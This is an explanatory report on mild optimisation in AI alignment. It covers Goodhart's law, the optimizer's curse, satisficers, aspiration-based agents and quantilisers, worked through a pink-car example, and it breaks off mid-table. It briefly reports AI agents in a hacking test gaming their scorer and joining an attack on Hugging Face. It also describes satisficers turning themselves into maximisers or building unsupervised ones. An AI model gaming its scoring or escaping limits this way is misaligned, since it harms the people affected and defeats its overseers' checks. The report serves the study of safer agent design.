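# Mild optimisation: limiting how hard a planning agent searches for the best plan

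## Why searching for the best plan produces extreme plans

Mild optimisation is the pursuit of an objective without trying to get the highest possible score. The idea comes from AI alignment, the field that studies how to get artificial systems to do what their designers want. It responds to a concern about planning agents, which consider possible courses of action (plans), predict their results and choose among them. An agent that always chooses the plan with the highest expected score is a maximiser. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of open problems about agents that are part of the world they act on, describes the simplest version of this rule as arg max, which takes a function from actions to rewards and returns the action with the highest reward. The rule selects the top-scoring plan however small its lead over the others.

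The usual illustration is painting cars pink. In *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2016) asks how to build a generally capable AI that people could safely tell to paint all the cars on Earth pink, and that would do just that. He wants to rule out plans such as filling the reachable universe with tiny pink cars, painting everything pink in case some of it counts as a car, or building self-replicating machines that keep running after every car is painted. Under mild optimisation, which some writers call "soft optimisation", a system told to paint one car pink does so and then stops, "because it's not optimizing that hard". Limiting the goal to one car does not guarantee that the agent will stop, since it can still make itself more certain that the car is pink. Penalising side effects is a separate remedy.

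Designers can rarely write down everything they care about, so they give the agent a proxy objective, a score that only approximates what they want. A plan's hidden harm is the harm that the proxy objective does not measure. Optimising such a score makes it a worse guide to what the designers want. This problem is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. The law is popularly worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

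*Goodhart's Curse*, a reference article on the forum LessWrong, gives two everyday examples. If regulators require banks to hold 3% capital reserves under some exact definition, accountants rearrange the balance sheets to fit the definition, and the figure becomes a worse guide to whether the bank is sound. IBM once paid programmers by the line of code, which must have weakened any link between lines of code and useful work. Neither people nor an AI need to be malicious for this to happen, because an agent that looks for very high scores is looking where the score is unusually likely to exceed the true value.

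Agents have already found such routes in practice. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes how OpenAI agents behaved in a hacking test in July 2026. The agents, many of which had been given impossible tasks, looked for ways to fool the automated scorer. About 700 of them joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face, apparently to find out how the scorer worked.

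### Five plans for one car

Suppose an agent has five plans for turning a car pink, and its proxy objective is the chance that the car ends up pink. Its designers trust a particular probability distribution over plans, called the reference distribution, perhaps because it describes what ordinary people do with such a request. The numbers are invented, and the unit of hidden harm is arbitrary, with 1 being roughly as bad as a needless bill.

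| Plan | Reference probability | Proxy score (chance the car ends up pink) | Hidden cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Half-hearted attempt | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0 |
| B. Paint by hand | 0.4 | 0.90 | 0 |
| C. Hire a body shop | 0.099 | 0.97 | 1 |
| D. Repaint repeatedly and lock the car away | 0.000999 | 0.999 | 10 |
| E. Seize resources to guard the car for ever | 0.000001 | 0.99999 | 1,000,000 |

The maximiser chooses plan E because it compares only the scores, and E's is the highest. Comparing each plan with the one before it in the table shows how bad this choice is. Painting by hand rather than half-heartedly adds 0.70 to the chance of a pink car at no extra hidden cost. The body shop adds another 0.07 at a hidden cost of 1, or about 14 units of cost per unit of probability. Plan D adds 0.029 for 9 more units, or about 310 per unit of probability. Plan E adds only 0.00099 for a further 999,990 units,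 or about a billion per unit of probability.

An agent could instead ignore the scores and draw a plan at random from the reference distribution. Its mean score would be 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.90 + 0.099 × 0.97 plus two tiny terms, or 0.557. Its mean hidden cost would be 1.109, of which 1.000 comes from plan E, even though E is drawn only once in a million times. Random drawing is therefore fairly harmless but not very good at getting the car painted pink. The maximiser nearly always produces a pink car, but its expected hidden cost is about 900,000 times as high.

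In the table, it is only an assumption that the plans with the best scores are the harmful ones, but there is a reason to expect something like this. After a careful paint job, the remaining chance of failure comes from unlikely events such as theft, vandalism or a bad batch of paint. Guarding against less and less likely events takes more and more control over the surroundings, which other people are also using.

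Plan E's score is accurate. The car would be pink with probability 0.99999, and all the harm is in something the score leaves out. Real agents, however, have to estimate their scores, and the search then introduces another error.

### The winner's score is too high

If a customer picks the higher-rated of two equally good body shops, that shop's rating will be too high on average, even if neither rating is biased. Suppose each rating is independently equally likely to be one point too high or one point too low. Three times in four, at least one rating is too high, so the chosen shop's rating overstates its quality by a point. One time in four, both are too low, so it understates the shop's quality by a point. The average overstatement is half a point. With ten shops, all the ratings are too low only once in 1,024 times, and the average overstatement rises to 0.998 points.

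Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse (Smith and Winkler 2006, *The Optimizer's Curse*). *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim 2019) reproduces Smith and Winkler's figures for equally good options whose estimates have independent, normally distributed (bell-shaped) errors. On average, the highest score overstates that option's value by 0.56 standard deviations of the error with two options, 0.85 with three, 1.03 with four and 1.54 with ten. The same calculation gives about 2.04 for thirty options and about 4.9 for a million, so the overstatement keeps growing, but slowly.

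Ben-Haim also has a short proof that the average error can never favour the chooser, whatever the shape of the noise, so long as each estimate is unbiased. Call the option with the highest estimate the winner, and the option with the highest true value the best. Then

winner's estimate − winner's true value ≥ winner's estimate − best true value ≥ best option's estimate − best true value.

The left-hand step holds because no option has a higher true value than the truly best option, and the right-hand step holds because no estimate is higher than the winner's. The last quantity averages zero, so the winner's overstatement averages zero or more.

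*A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) makes the same point about candidates whose scores build up over many noisy steps. When all the candidates have the same mean, the leader's expected score is the sum of a "selection premium" for each step, defined as the expected increase in the leading score from the next round of noise. Since no candidate is better than any other, the bias comes entirely from selecting the highest score.

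The overstatement is smaller when the estimates share their errors (every quote rests on the same wrong price for paint), because a shared error does not help any one option to win. It is also smaller when the options' true values differ more. For three options, *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) puts the overstatement at 0.85 standard deviations when the true values are equal, 0.54 when neighbouring values lie one standard deviation apart, and 0.07 when they lie three apart. The original paper gave 0.22 for the middle case, so the overstatement shrinks considerably less there than first reported.

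The effect described so far leads to disappointment rather than disaster. Someone who hires the top-rated of ten equally good shops gets an ordinary paint job and feels a bit let down. *Goodhart's Curse* says that if true value and proxy are jointly normal and positively correlated, taking the highest proxy score is still the best way to get a high true value, and the result will probably be very good. The article also says that nobody has yet written down convincing exact conditions for when the curse applies.

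The problem is worse when some estimates are much noisier than others. The same article gives an example with five actions worth $10 each, whose estimates have a standard deviation of $2, and five actions that each lose $20, whose estimates have a standard deviation of $100. The highest estimate belongs to one of the losing actions about nine times in ten. An agent that knows a lot about paint and very little about self-replicating machinery is in roughly this position. Its errors are largest for the strangest plans, so a search that includes more strange plans will tend to choose one.

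The natural fix is to distrust high estimates in proportion to their noise, by combining each with a prior (what one believed about values before seeing the estimate). Demski and Garrabrant give a case where this works well. In their example, the true value has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the measurement is off by exactly 10, up or down with equal probability. A reading of 10.4 then almost certainly means a true value of 0.4, because the alternative, 20.4, is extremely unlikely, so the correction removes nearly all the noise. But the correction depends on the prior being accurate. Demski and Garrabrant ask whether anyone should trust a prior to foresee the problems in proposals that a search has optimised to look good to that prior. This seems doubtful, because a wide search will find the flaws in the prior much as it found the flaws in the score. Correcting for noise also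 can't account for a harm that both the score and the prior leave out.

Plan E is an example of what *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) calls "extremal" failure, in which the worlds where the proxy takes extreme values differ from the ordinary worlds where people observed it to track the goal. The paper distinguishes this from "regressional" failure, which comes from noise. It also lists a causal variant, in which raising the proxy doesn't advance the goal because the link between them was never causal (Demski and Garrabrant's example is carrying an umbrella to make it rain), and an adversarial variant, in which other agents manipulate the proxy.

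Extremal failure is the kind that produces extreme plans, and testing gives little warning of it. Someone who tested the pink-car score on a thousand plans from the reference distribution would see about 999 cases of A, B and C, in which higher scores mostly mean better work and the hidden cost never exceeds 1. They would see D about once and have a one in a thousand chance of seeing E at all. Demski and Garrabrant make the general point that typical outputs avoid extremal failure and that optimising too hard leads away from typical outputs, but it is difficult to define "too hard".

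### Measuring optimisation pressure

Optimisation pressure is how strongly a way of choosing concentrates on high-scoring plans, compared with a reference distribution. Yudkowsky's essay *Measuring Optimization Power* measures it in bits, as the base-two logarithm of one over the chance that a random selection would do at least as well. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* replaces random selection with a default distribution, so two bits means a result that the default had a one-in-four chance of equalling. An agent that restricts itself to the top fraction q of the reference distribution therefore exerts log₂(1/q) bits. For the top 1% that is 6.64 bits, and each additional bit halves the fraction the agent chooses from.

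The other common measure is the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler). For each plan, take the logarithm of the probability the agent gives it divided by the probability the reference gives it, then average over what the agent actually does:

KL = Σ p(plan) × log₂ [ p(plan) / r(plan) ]

where p is the agent's distribution and r the reference. Base-two logarithms give bits and natural logarithms give nats, with 1 bit equal to about 0.69 nats. For an agent that always takes the same plan, the two measures come out as follows.

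| Plan taken every time | Share of the reference scoring at least as high | Bits by share, log₂(1/share) | KL divergence in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| B | 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.32 |
| C | 0.1 | 3.32 | 3.34 |
| D | 0.001 | 9.97 | 9.97 |
| E | 0.000001 | 19.93 | 19.93 |

The maximiser scores 19.93 bits (13.8 nats) on both measures, but the measures can disagree for milder agents. An agent that always makes a half-hearted attempt is not optimising at all, and its share measure is zero. Its KL divergence is still one bit, because KL divergence counts any departure from the reference, including towards laziness. The two measures agree exactly when an agent picks from the top fraction in the reference's own proportions. For example, picking from the top half in this way doubles the probability of each of B, C, D and E, and scores one bit on both measures.

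Neither figure depends on how much better one plan scores than another. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* treats this as a flaw in the share measure. The second best of three outcomes gets the same number of bits whether it is nearly as good as the best or barely better than the worst. In the pink-car case, the ten bits between D and E add less than a thousandth of a point of probability per bit. A reader commenting on that post objects that finding the right default distribution is "the entire problem, basically". The objection has force, since under a default distribution that gave E one chance in a hundred, always taking E would require only 6.64 bits. Neither formula accounts for hidden harm. If plan E used a rare, harmless enamel that never fades, the maximiser would still be exerting 19.93 bits, even though everyone would be very happy with the car.

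## Accepting a good-enough plan

A customer who wants her car repainted usually calls shops until one offers decent work at a decent price, then stops looking. The economist Herbert Simon called this satisficing in 1956. Dumas and Heitzig (2023), in *Aspiration-based Q-Learning*, state his definition as a stopping rule, in which the agent looks through its options until it finds one whose return exceeds its aspiration, a figure fixed in advance.

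An agent that really stopped like this might never consider plan E. But writers on AI use the word for several different rules, which fail in different ways.

### A ceiling, a threshold and a target

One rule gives the agent a capped utility function, in which outcomes beyond some point add no further value, but the agent still maximises expected utility. A second rule sets a threshold on expected utility, and the agent accepts any plan that reaches it. A third sets a target, and the agent looks for a plan whose expected utility equals that figure, so plans that overshoot or fall short both fail. In the rest of this report, "satisficer" means an agent with a threshold.

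The pink-car score already has a ceiling, because it effectively counts a pink car as 1 and any other outcome as 0, and a second pink car adds nothing. The agent still chooses plan E because its expected score is 0.99999 rather than 0.999. A ceiling on the score doesn't stop the agent from trying to make the outcome more certain.

Arbital's *Task (AI goal)*, a page from a reference site on AI alignment, makes the same point with the sorcerer's apprentice. A broomstick gets a utility of 1 if a cauldron is at least 90% full by one o'clock, and 0 otherwise. The cauldron soon looks full, but the broomstick's cameras or memory might be faulty, so the probability it assigns to the cauldron being full never quite reaches 1. Another bucket always raises that probability slightly, so the broomstick keeps adding water until the workshop floods.

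If the broomstick accepts any plan with an expected utility of at least 0.95, it can fill the cauldron and stop without adding the extra bucket. Arbital tentatively counts this as a properly bounded task, because there is no endless series of plans that each take more effort than the last and rate higher under the agent's own rule. But flooding the workshop also meets the threshold, so it is still allowed.

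In the pink-car table, a threshold of 0.95 rules out plans A and B and permits C, D and E alike. It leaves open which of the three the agent takes. An agent that considers plans roughly in the order people would think of them, and stops at the first that passes, hires the body shop at a hidden cost of 1. An agent that happens to sort its plans by score before checking them seizes resources to guard the car for ever. One that picks among the three with equal probability has an expected hidden cost of about 333,000. Lowering the threshold to 0.90 lets in painting by hand, but it doesn't remove plan E, because lowering a threshold can only lengthen the list of permitted plans. Nearly all the safety therefore comes from how the agent picks among acceptable plans, which the threshold doesn't specify. (Quantilisers, the subject of the next section, fill this gap by drawing from a trusted distribution.)

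### How a satisficer can become a maximiser

The gap matters more if the agent's plans can include changing itself. In *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), Stuart Armstrong argues that a self-improving satisficer can very easily reach its threshold by turning itself into a maximiser.

1. A satisficer accepts any strategy whose expected utility reaches its threshold, whatever the strategy involves.
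2. A self-improving agent's strategies include rewriting the part of itself that makes decisions.
3. Expected utility is at least as high with a maximiser at work as with an otherwise equivalent satisficer, because the maximiser always makes the decision with the highest expected utility and the satisficer sometimes doesn't.
4. So if the satisficer has some strategy that reaches the threshold, becoming a maximiser and leaving the job to it reaches the threshold too.
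5. If the original strategy is complicated and the rewriting is simple, becoming a maximiser is the easier way.

Armstrong concludes that satisficers are likely to be as dangerous as maximisers, unless very well-made rules ban them from using any version of this trick. He allows one exception to the third premise, for a world where other agents specifically punish maximisers.

The first four premises show only that a satisficer may become a maximiser. The word "want" in the title makes the claim stronger. A commenter on the post asked why an agent that already expects to reach its threshold wouldn't be content to stay as it is. Armstrong replied that becoming a maximiser meets the requirement, whereas staying a satisficer might not.

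Another commenter, BruceyB, gave a counterexample in which a satisficer can meet its threshold only by becoming a maximiser. Sally, a satisficer with a threshold of 9 paperclips, goes on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and she gets 10 if she refuses. Sally knows she would accept the 9 because it meets her threshold, so her expected total before the toss is (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5. A maximiser would refuse the 9 and expect (8 + 10)/2 = 9, so Sally would meet her threshold if she rewrote herself as a maximiser before the toss.

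Sally can avoid this by choosing a whole strategy in advance instead of judging each move as it comes. She could then plan to refuse the 9 and keep to the plan without any rewriting. Armstrong concluded that such a satisficer already behaves like a maximiser. That is true on the game show, where only one strategy reaches 9. But as a reader replied, when several strategies pass, this satisficer can still choose among them by its original tie-breaking rule, so it stays closer to what it was than a maximiser would.

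Some of the other objections are about definitions. One reader proposed counting at most 9 paperclips in any outcome, which is a ceiling rather than a threshold. An agent with a threshold of 9 would accept a one in 10^100 chance of getting 10^101 paperclips, because the average is 10. An agent that counts at most 9 per outcome values that gamble at almost nothing and would rather make 9 paperclips. That seems much more sensible, but Armstrong replied to a similar proposal that an agent with a bounded utility function is already a maximiser, and it has the same problem as the broomstick.

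Locking the agent's code isn't enough either. A satisficer that can't rewrite itself can still build a maximiser to do the job, and that maximiser may keep running unsupervised after the satisficer has reached its threshold. In the pink-car example, handing the car to a newly built maximiser and handing it to a body shop both pass the 0.95 threshold. Banning the construction of maximisers wouldn't solve the problem, since a simple self-copying machine that makes paperclips could be extremely dangerous without being anything like a maximiser. Armstrong's conclusion is weakest at its fifth premise, because how likely a satisficer is to take this route depends on how simple the rewriting is and on the order in which the agent considers its plans, and the definition of a satisficer doesn't determine either.

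An agent is reflectively consistent if it approves of its own way of choosing, and so would be willing to build another agent like itself. It is reflectively stable if it also has reason to preserve that way of choosing when it changes itself or builds other agents. A satisficer is not reflectively stable, because a maximising successor suits it as well as a satisficing one. Armstrong (2017), in *Not all non-maximisers become maximisers*, argues that it is not reflectively consistent either, because it sometimes prefers to become a maximiser. Sally would prefer this with a threshold of 9, but with a threshold of 8.5 she would approve of her own way of choosing. Satisficers are therefore reflectively consistent when the threshold is comfortably within reach, but may not be when it is close to the best anyone could do.

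### Making too high a score a failure

A satisficer never rejects a plan because its expected score is too high, so maximising is always acceptable to it. Armstrong (2017), in *Agents that don't become maximisers*, therefore considers an agent that aims for an expected utility within a set range and fails if it lands above or below it. Such an agent generally has no reason to become a maximiser, because a maximiser would exceed the range.

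A band-seeking agent can still have reason to become a different kind of agent. Adapting one of Armstrong's examples, suppose the band runs from just above 4 to just below 6, and three actions are worth 0, 4 and 11. One action will be removed at random, and the agent must choose between the other two. A maximiser would average (4 + 11 + 11)/3, or about 8.7, which is far too high. An agent that chooses 0 over 4, 4 over 11, and 11 over 0 would average exactly 5. But once the band-seeking agent learns that only 0 and 4 are left, nothing it does can land inside the band. It would do better to commit beforehand to the circular pattern of choices, in which no action ranks above both of the others. So although the band-seeking agent avoids becoming a maximiser, it is not reflectively stable.

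Armstrong also points out that a band doesn't exclude a random mixture of an extreme plan and a useless one. Suppose the target in the pink-car case is a 0.95 chance of a pink car. The agent can meet it by hiring the body shop with probability 5/7 and painting by hand with probability 2/7, for an expected hidden cost of about 0.7. It can also meet it by following plan E about 94% of the time and making a half-hearted attempt the other 6%, for an expected hidden cost of about 940,000. The target rules out choosing E every time, but that gives little protection.

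The SatisfIA research project, led by Jobst Heitzig at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, also gives the agent a target but tries to find a better mixture of actions for meeting it. Heitzig, Dima and Fischer (2024), in *[Aspiration-based designs] 2. Formal framework, basic algorithm*, recognise that some mixtures are bad. An agent told to restore the pre-industrial climate, as measured by global mean temperature, could get the average right by choosing at random between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect. Their algorithm is meant to hit the target through intermediate actions instead.

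### How an aspiration passes from one decision to the next

The agent has a model of its surroundings as a finite set of states. Each action leads to a next state with known probabilities and adds some amount to a running total, and the agent can never return to a state it has left. Its aspiration is the expected total it should achieve. The algorithm then works like this:

1. Before acting, the agent uses its model to compute the lowest and the highest expected total still achievable from each state, and from each action in that state. Everything in between is feasible.
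2. Each action gets an aspiration of its own. This is the current aspiration if it is feasible for that action, and otherwise the nearest value that is.
3. The agent picks two candidate actions, one with an aspiration at or below the current one and one with an aspiration at or above it.
4. It chooses between them at random, with probabilities that make their aspirations average out to the current one.
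5. It acts, sees which state it has reached, and sets a new aspiration at the same relative height in that state's feasible range as the old one had in the action's range. Then it goes back to step 2.

Heitzig and colleagues illustrate this with a shopping trip. The agent wants 2.5 apples on average. Public transport gets it to the market before closing two times in three, and otherwise it comes home with nothing. At the market it can buy one or two packs of three apples. The feasible range is therefore 3 to 6 apples once it is at the market, and 2 to 4 on average if it takes public transport.

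Suppose the candidates are staying at home and taking public transport. An expected total of 2.5 is feasible by public transport, so the agent sets off. That total is a quarter of the way from 2 to 4, so at the market the agent aspires to the value a quarter of the way from 3 to 6, which is 3.75. It then buys two packs with probability 1/4 and one pack with probability 3/4. This averages 3.75, and two-thirds of that is the original 2.5.

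Leaving the aspiration unchanged in step 2 wherever possible avoids much unnecessary randomisation. For example, an agent might want one apple and be able to buy at most one a day for two days. If it rescaled its aspiration at step 2 as well, it would toss a fair coin each day to decide whether to buy, and would end up with 0, 1 or 2 apples with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Under the actual rule, it ends up with exactly one apple, whichever day it buys it.

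The paper proves that if the model's probabilities are correct and the initial aspiration is feasible, the expected total equals the aspiration. The proof works backwards from the final states. The random choice in step 4 preserves the average by construction. The rescaling in step 5 also preserves it, because the lowest and highest totals for an action are averages over the states it might lead to. If the initial aspiration isn't feasible, no policy (rule for choosing actions) could achieve it.

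The theorem does not protect against hidden harm, because its proof holds for any suitable pair of candidates in step 3, including plans A and E. Protection has to come from how the agent chooses the candidates. One reader suggested drawing them from some "mostly safe" distribution, since a policy that comes as close as possible to the target might contain intense optimisation for getting that close. One of the authors agreed.

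*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to several measures at once. The aspiration is a convex set, meaning a region that contains the straight line between any two of its points. An example is buying ten pieces of fruit, in any mixture of apples and oranges, for at most a euro apiece. With d measures, the agent first finds d + 1 reference policies whose expected totals are the corners of a simplex (a triangle if there are two measures). At each step it shifts the aspiration set, shrinking it if necessary, until it fits inside the simplex for a candidate action. The agent may pick one candidate freely from all its actions. The other candidates counteract it, and the agent gives the free candidate as much probability as the aspiration allows.

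Dima and colleagues prove that a suitable mixture always exists and that the agent fulfils any aspiration that overlaps the initial simplex. They could not prove how long the search for reference policies takes, but they conjecture that the number of attempts grows in proportion to the number of measures, d. In 1,000 simulations for each d from one to eight, the average number of attempts stayed below 2d + 1.

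Safety criteria can guide the agent's choice of the free candidate. One criterion the paper proposes, disordering potential, measures how unpredictable the agent could make the future from a given state if it tried, and the agent should avoid states where this is high. Another is KL divergence from a default policy, perhaps learned from people doing similar tasks. The paper advises against minimising any of these, as that would bring back extreme optimisation, and suggests giving better-rated actions a higher probability instead. It also suggests that choosing at random among adequate actions may be useful in itself, because a random action is very unlikely to be harmful in some special way. This is plausible as long as harmful actions are rare among the adequate ones, but in the pink-car table, one in three of the plans that pass 0.95 is plan E. The paper's simulations measure how quickly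 the algorithm finds reference policies, so they provide no evidence about whether the safety criteria reduce harm.

### Learning to hit a target

All these guarantees assume that the agent knows the probabilities. Dumas and Heitzig tried to drop this assumption by using Q-learning, in which an agent learns from experience how much future reward to expect after each action. They tested the agents on a repeated choice among noisy rewards, a small boat-racing game and an empty grid with an exit.

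Their simplest design keeps the agent at a fixed relative height between the lowest- and highest-valued actions. Dumas (2023), in *Satisficing Reinforcement learning*, writes this height as

λ = (aspiration − lowest value) / (highest value − lowest value)

so that λ = 0 gives a minimiser and λ = 1 a maximiser. Fixing λ guarantees little about the total reward. The total rose in a straight line with λ in the repeated-choice task, but roughly with its square in the boat race. An agent with a λ well below 1 could still come close enough to maximising to exploit a flaw in its reward.

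The alternative is to fix the total and update the aspiration along the way. A "hard update" subtracts each reward from the aspiration as it arrives, but this can leave a remainder that is no longer feasible. Aspiration rescaling, the learning version of step 5 above, avoids this in theory, but it was unstable in the experiments, and hard updates worked better. Early in training, the agent underestimated future reward, so it took the highest-reward actions at the start of each episode, overshot, and later learned to avoid reward towards the end.

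This happened because rescaling needs accurate values. An ordinary Q-learner finds the best policy as long as it ranks the actions correctly, even if every value is badly off. When Dumas and Heitzig trained the upper and lower bounds separately, the policies behind them had settled after 100,000 steps, but the values were still too low. After a million steps, rescaling did as well as hard updates in the repeated-choice task and the boat race, but still did poorly on the empty grid. These are preliminary results from a two-month internship, and the instability may well be fixable, but it is unfortunate that an agent meant to avoid maximising collected as much reward as it could when its estimates were bad.

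A reader worried that a powerful agent would go to unreasonable lengths to ensure it got exactly the right number of apples. The reply was that the agent cares only about the average over many trials, so it gains nothing from being certain about any one of them. This does remove the broomstick's reason for adding another bucket.

### When no option is good enough

So far the threshold or target has been within reach. Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi (2026), in *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting*, study what happens when it isn't, using a bandit problem, in which an agent chooses repeatedly among options with unknown average rewards. Their agent follows a rule called Risk-sensitive Satisficing (RS). At each step it takes the option with the highest value of

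(share of past trials spent on the option) × (its average reward so far − satisfaction level)

The agent picks the option with the highest value, which is the option's share of past trials multiplied by the difference between its average reward and the satisfaction level. If some option's average exceeds the level, the agent favours a good option that it has tried often. If none does, every value is negative, and a small share of trials brings a value closer to zero, so the agent goes back to neglected options. Suppose it has tried one option 90 times with an average reward of 0.7, and another 10 times with an average of 0.3. With a level of 0.6, the values are 0.09 and −0.03, and the agent stays with the better option. With a level of 0.8, they are −0.09 and −0.05, so it switches to the worse one. If the averages stay the same, it will spend a sixth of its trials on the worse option in the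 long run.

The main experiment had eight options that paid either 0 or 1, with each option's probability of paying 1 drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Results were averaged over 1,000 simulations. The measure was regret, the total expected reward an agent loses by not always choosing the best option. In one condition the satisfaction level was halfway between the best and second-best options, so only the best option met it. In the other it was 1.0, which is effectively unreachable. The experiment compared RS with Softsatisficing (a randomised version of RS), SAT-UCB+ (which explores optimistically until some option meets the level), and, as a baseline, Thompson sampling (a standard optimising method).

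With the halfway level, RS and Softsatisficing had less regret than SAT-UCB+. With the level at 1.0, they never stopped exploring, so their regret grew linearly. A version of RS that adjusts its own level did better in that setting, and again had less regret than SAT-UCB+. It keeps the level high while there is little evidence against the other options, then lowers it towards the best average seen so far as that evidence grows. An earlier proof that RS has finite regret when the level lies between the best and second-best options doesn't apply to this version.

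Regret is an odd measure for mild optimisation, because it counts anything short of the maximum as a loss, and these bandits have no hidden downsides. By that measure, the adjustable agent succeeds because it settles on the best option it can find, much as a maximiser would. If the pink-car threshold is 0.999999, no plan in the table reaches it. A satisficer that insists on the threshold keeps looking for stranger and stranger plans, while one that lowers it to the best available score takes plan E. To avoid both outcomes, a satisficer's designers need to know beforehand roughly what ordinary plans can achieve.

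## Sampling from the better plans: the quantiliser

A satisficer's threshold does not determine which acceptable plan the agent takes. In 2015 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed an agent with a rule for choosing. It ranks plans by expected score and draws one at random from the top fraction q of a trusted reference distribution. She called this agent a quantiliser and wrote it up for AAAI's 2016 workshop *AI, Ethics, and Society*. According to *New paper*, MIRI's short summary of her work, a quantiliser behaves like a compromise between a human and a maximiser if the reference distribution describes what people would do.

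In MIRI's example, a system that has to cure cancer could lower cancer rates by raising the rate of some other fatal illness, and a badly written score might rate that plan very highly. But people hardly ever respond to cancer that way, so the reference gives the plan almost no probability, and the quantiliser is unlikely to draw it.

### No plan becomes much more likely

We can find a quantiliser's probabilities by sorting the plans from highest score to lowest and adding up their reference probabilities in that order until the total reaches q. Every plan above this cutoff gets its reference probability divided by q. If the cutoff falls partway through a plan, that plan gets the remaining probability, and plans below the cutoff get none. A 1-quantiliser imitates the reference, and as q shrinks towards zero the agent becomes a maximiser over the plans with nonzero reference probability.

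In the pink-car table, plans C, D and E have a combined reference probability of exactly 0.1, so a 0.1-quantiliser draws only from those three. It hires the body shop with probability 0.99, repaints the car and locks it away with probability 0.00999, and seizes resources with probability 0.00001. Its mean score is about 0.970. Its mean hidden cost is

0.99 × 1 + 0.00999 × 10 + 0.00001 × 1,000,000 = 11.09

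which is exactly ten times the reference's 1.109, but far below the 333,000 or so of a satisficer that picks among the same three plans with equal probability.

Taylor proved that the increase can never be more than 1/q-fold. Write p for the quantiliser's probabilities and r for the reference's. By construction, p is at most r/q for every plan. Multiply both sides by the plan's hidden cost, which is never negative, and add up over all the plans:

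Σ p(plan) × cost(plan) ≤ (1/q) × Σ r(plan) × cost(plan)

So a 0.1-quantiliser has at most ten times the reference's expected hidden cost, and a 0.01-quantiliser at most a hundred times. This limit holds for every possible hidden cost, so nobody needs to know what the cost is or which plans have it. The pink-car agent's expected hidden cost is exactly ten times the reference's because all the hidden cost in the table comes from plans in the top tenth. If painting by hand also had some hidden cost, the increase would be less than tenfold.

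The same cap helps with the satisficer's tendency to become a maximiser. Building a maximiser is a good way to reach a threshold, but as MIRI points out, it isn't necessarily a good way to quantilise. If the reference assigns that plan a probability of one in a million, a 0.1-quantiliser chooses it with a probability of at most one in 100,000.

The guarantee is only relative to the reference, though. Plan E still accounts for ten of the 11.09 units of expected cost, and if the reference gave E one chance in a hundred, the 0.1-quantiliser could choose it one time in ten. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* calls for a reference that could be sampled many times without ever producing a bad output, and suggests training a model on human actions to get one, though whether such a model could be trusted is a separate problem.

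### Why no other rule does better

Taylor showed that no other rule offers the same protection with a higher mean score if the designers know nothing about the hidden cost except its average under the reference.

Take any rule whose expected hidden cost is at most 1/q times the reference's, whatever the cost turns out to be. This must hold even when a single plan carries all the cost. The rule's expected cost is then p/r times the reference's, where p and r are the two probabilities of that one plan, so p can be at most r/q. Any plan might be the costly one, so the cap applies to all of them. (If the reference never takes a plan, r is zero, and a rule that sometimes takes it has no limit on its relative cost at all.)

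The quantiliser is the distribution over plans with the highest mean score under these caps. It gives the top-scoring plan as much probability as the cap allows, then does the same for the next plan, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1. In the pink-car case with a tenfold cap, E can have at most 0.00001, D at most 0.00999 and C at most 0.99. These add up to 1, so nothing is left for painting by hand, and moving any probability to a lower-scoring plan would lower the mean score.

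The proof depends on the designers not knowing which plan is harmful. If they knew it was plan E, they could ban that plan and do much better than any quantiliser, so quantilising is meant for harms that nobody thought to list.

### Playing against an adversary

Taylor also described the quantiliser as a way of coping with an inaccurate score. In this setting, the score differs from the true value by at most k on average over plans drawn from the reference. An imaginary adversary picks the true values, within that limit, to make the agent's choice turn out as badly as possible.

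The adversary has no reason to make any plan better than its score, so it uses its whole allowance to make plans worse. It does the most damage by concentrating on whichever plan has the highest ratio of p to r. For instance, making plan E worse by 1,000 uses up only 0.001 of the allowance, since the reference takes E once in a million times. A maximiser, which always takes E, would lose the full 1,000. A quantiliser keeps the ratio at or below 1/q for every plan, so its true value is at least

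mean score − k/q

and by the argument above, no other rule with the same largest ratio can promise more. The agent can pick the q that makes this guarantee as high as possible, and do nothing if the guarantee is negative for every q (assuming that doing nothing is worth zero).

The less accurate the score is, the less hard the agent should optimise it. With the pink-car scores, an average error of 0.001 makes q = 0.1 the best choice, which guarantees a value of 0.960. If the average error is 0.01, the best choice is q = 0.5, which guarantees 0.894. At 0.4 the agent should imitate the reference, which guarantees 0.157, and at 0.6 it should leave the car alone.

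This would be a good way to set q if anyone could measure k. The obvious way to estimate k is to check a sample of ordinary plans, but the sample would almost certainly miss plan E, making the estimate about ten times too low. The quantilising agents in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) similarly need a threshold from outside, and the paper leaves open under what circumstances an agent could adjust the threshold by itself as it gains experience.

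### When q is too large or too small

Stuart Armstrong illustrated the choice of q by plotting plans by their score and hidden harm. A quantiliser suits the case where most plans score modestly and do little harm, a smaller group scores better and still does little harm, and a much smaller group scores best but is very harmful. The quantiliser does well if its top fraction consists mostly of good, harmless plans. If q is too large, it draws many mediocre plans, and if q is too small, only the harmful ones are left.

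The pink-car table has roughly this shape. To put score and hidden cost on one scale, suppose each unit of hidden cost cancels a thousandth of a pink car. True value is then the mean score minus a thousandth of the mean hidden cost.

| q | Mean score | Mean hidden cost | Chance of plan E | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.557 | 1.11 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.556 |
| 0.5 | 0.914 | 2.22 | 1 in 500,000 | 0.912 |
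| 0.1 | 0.970 | 11.09 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.959 |
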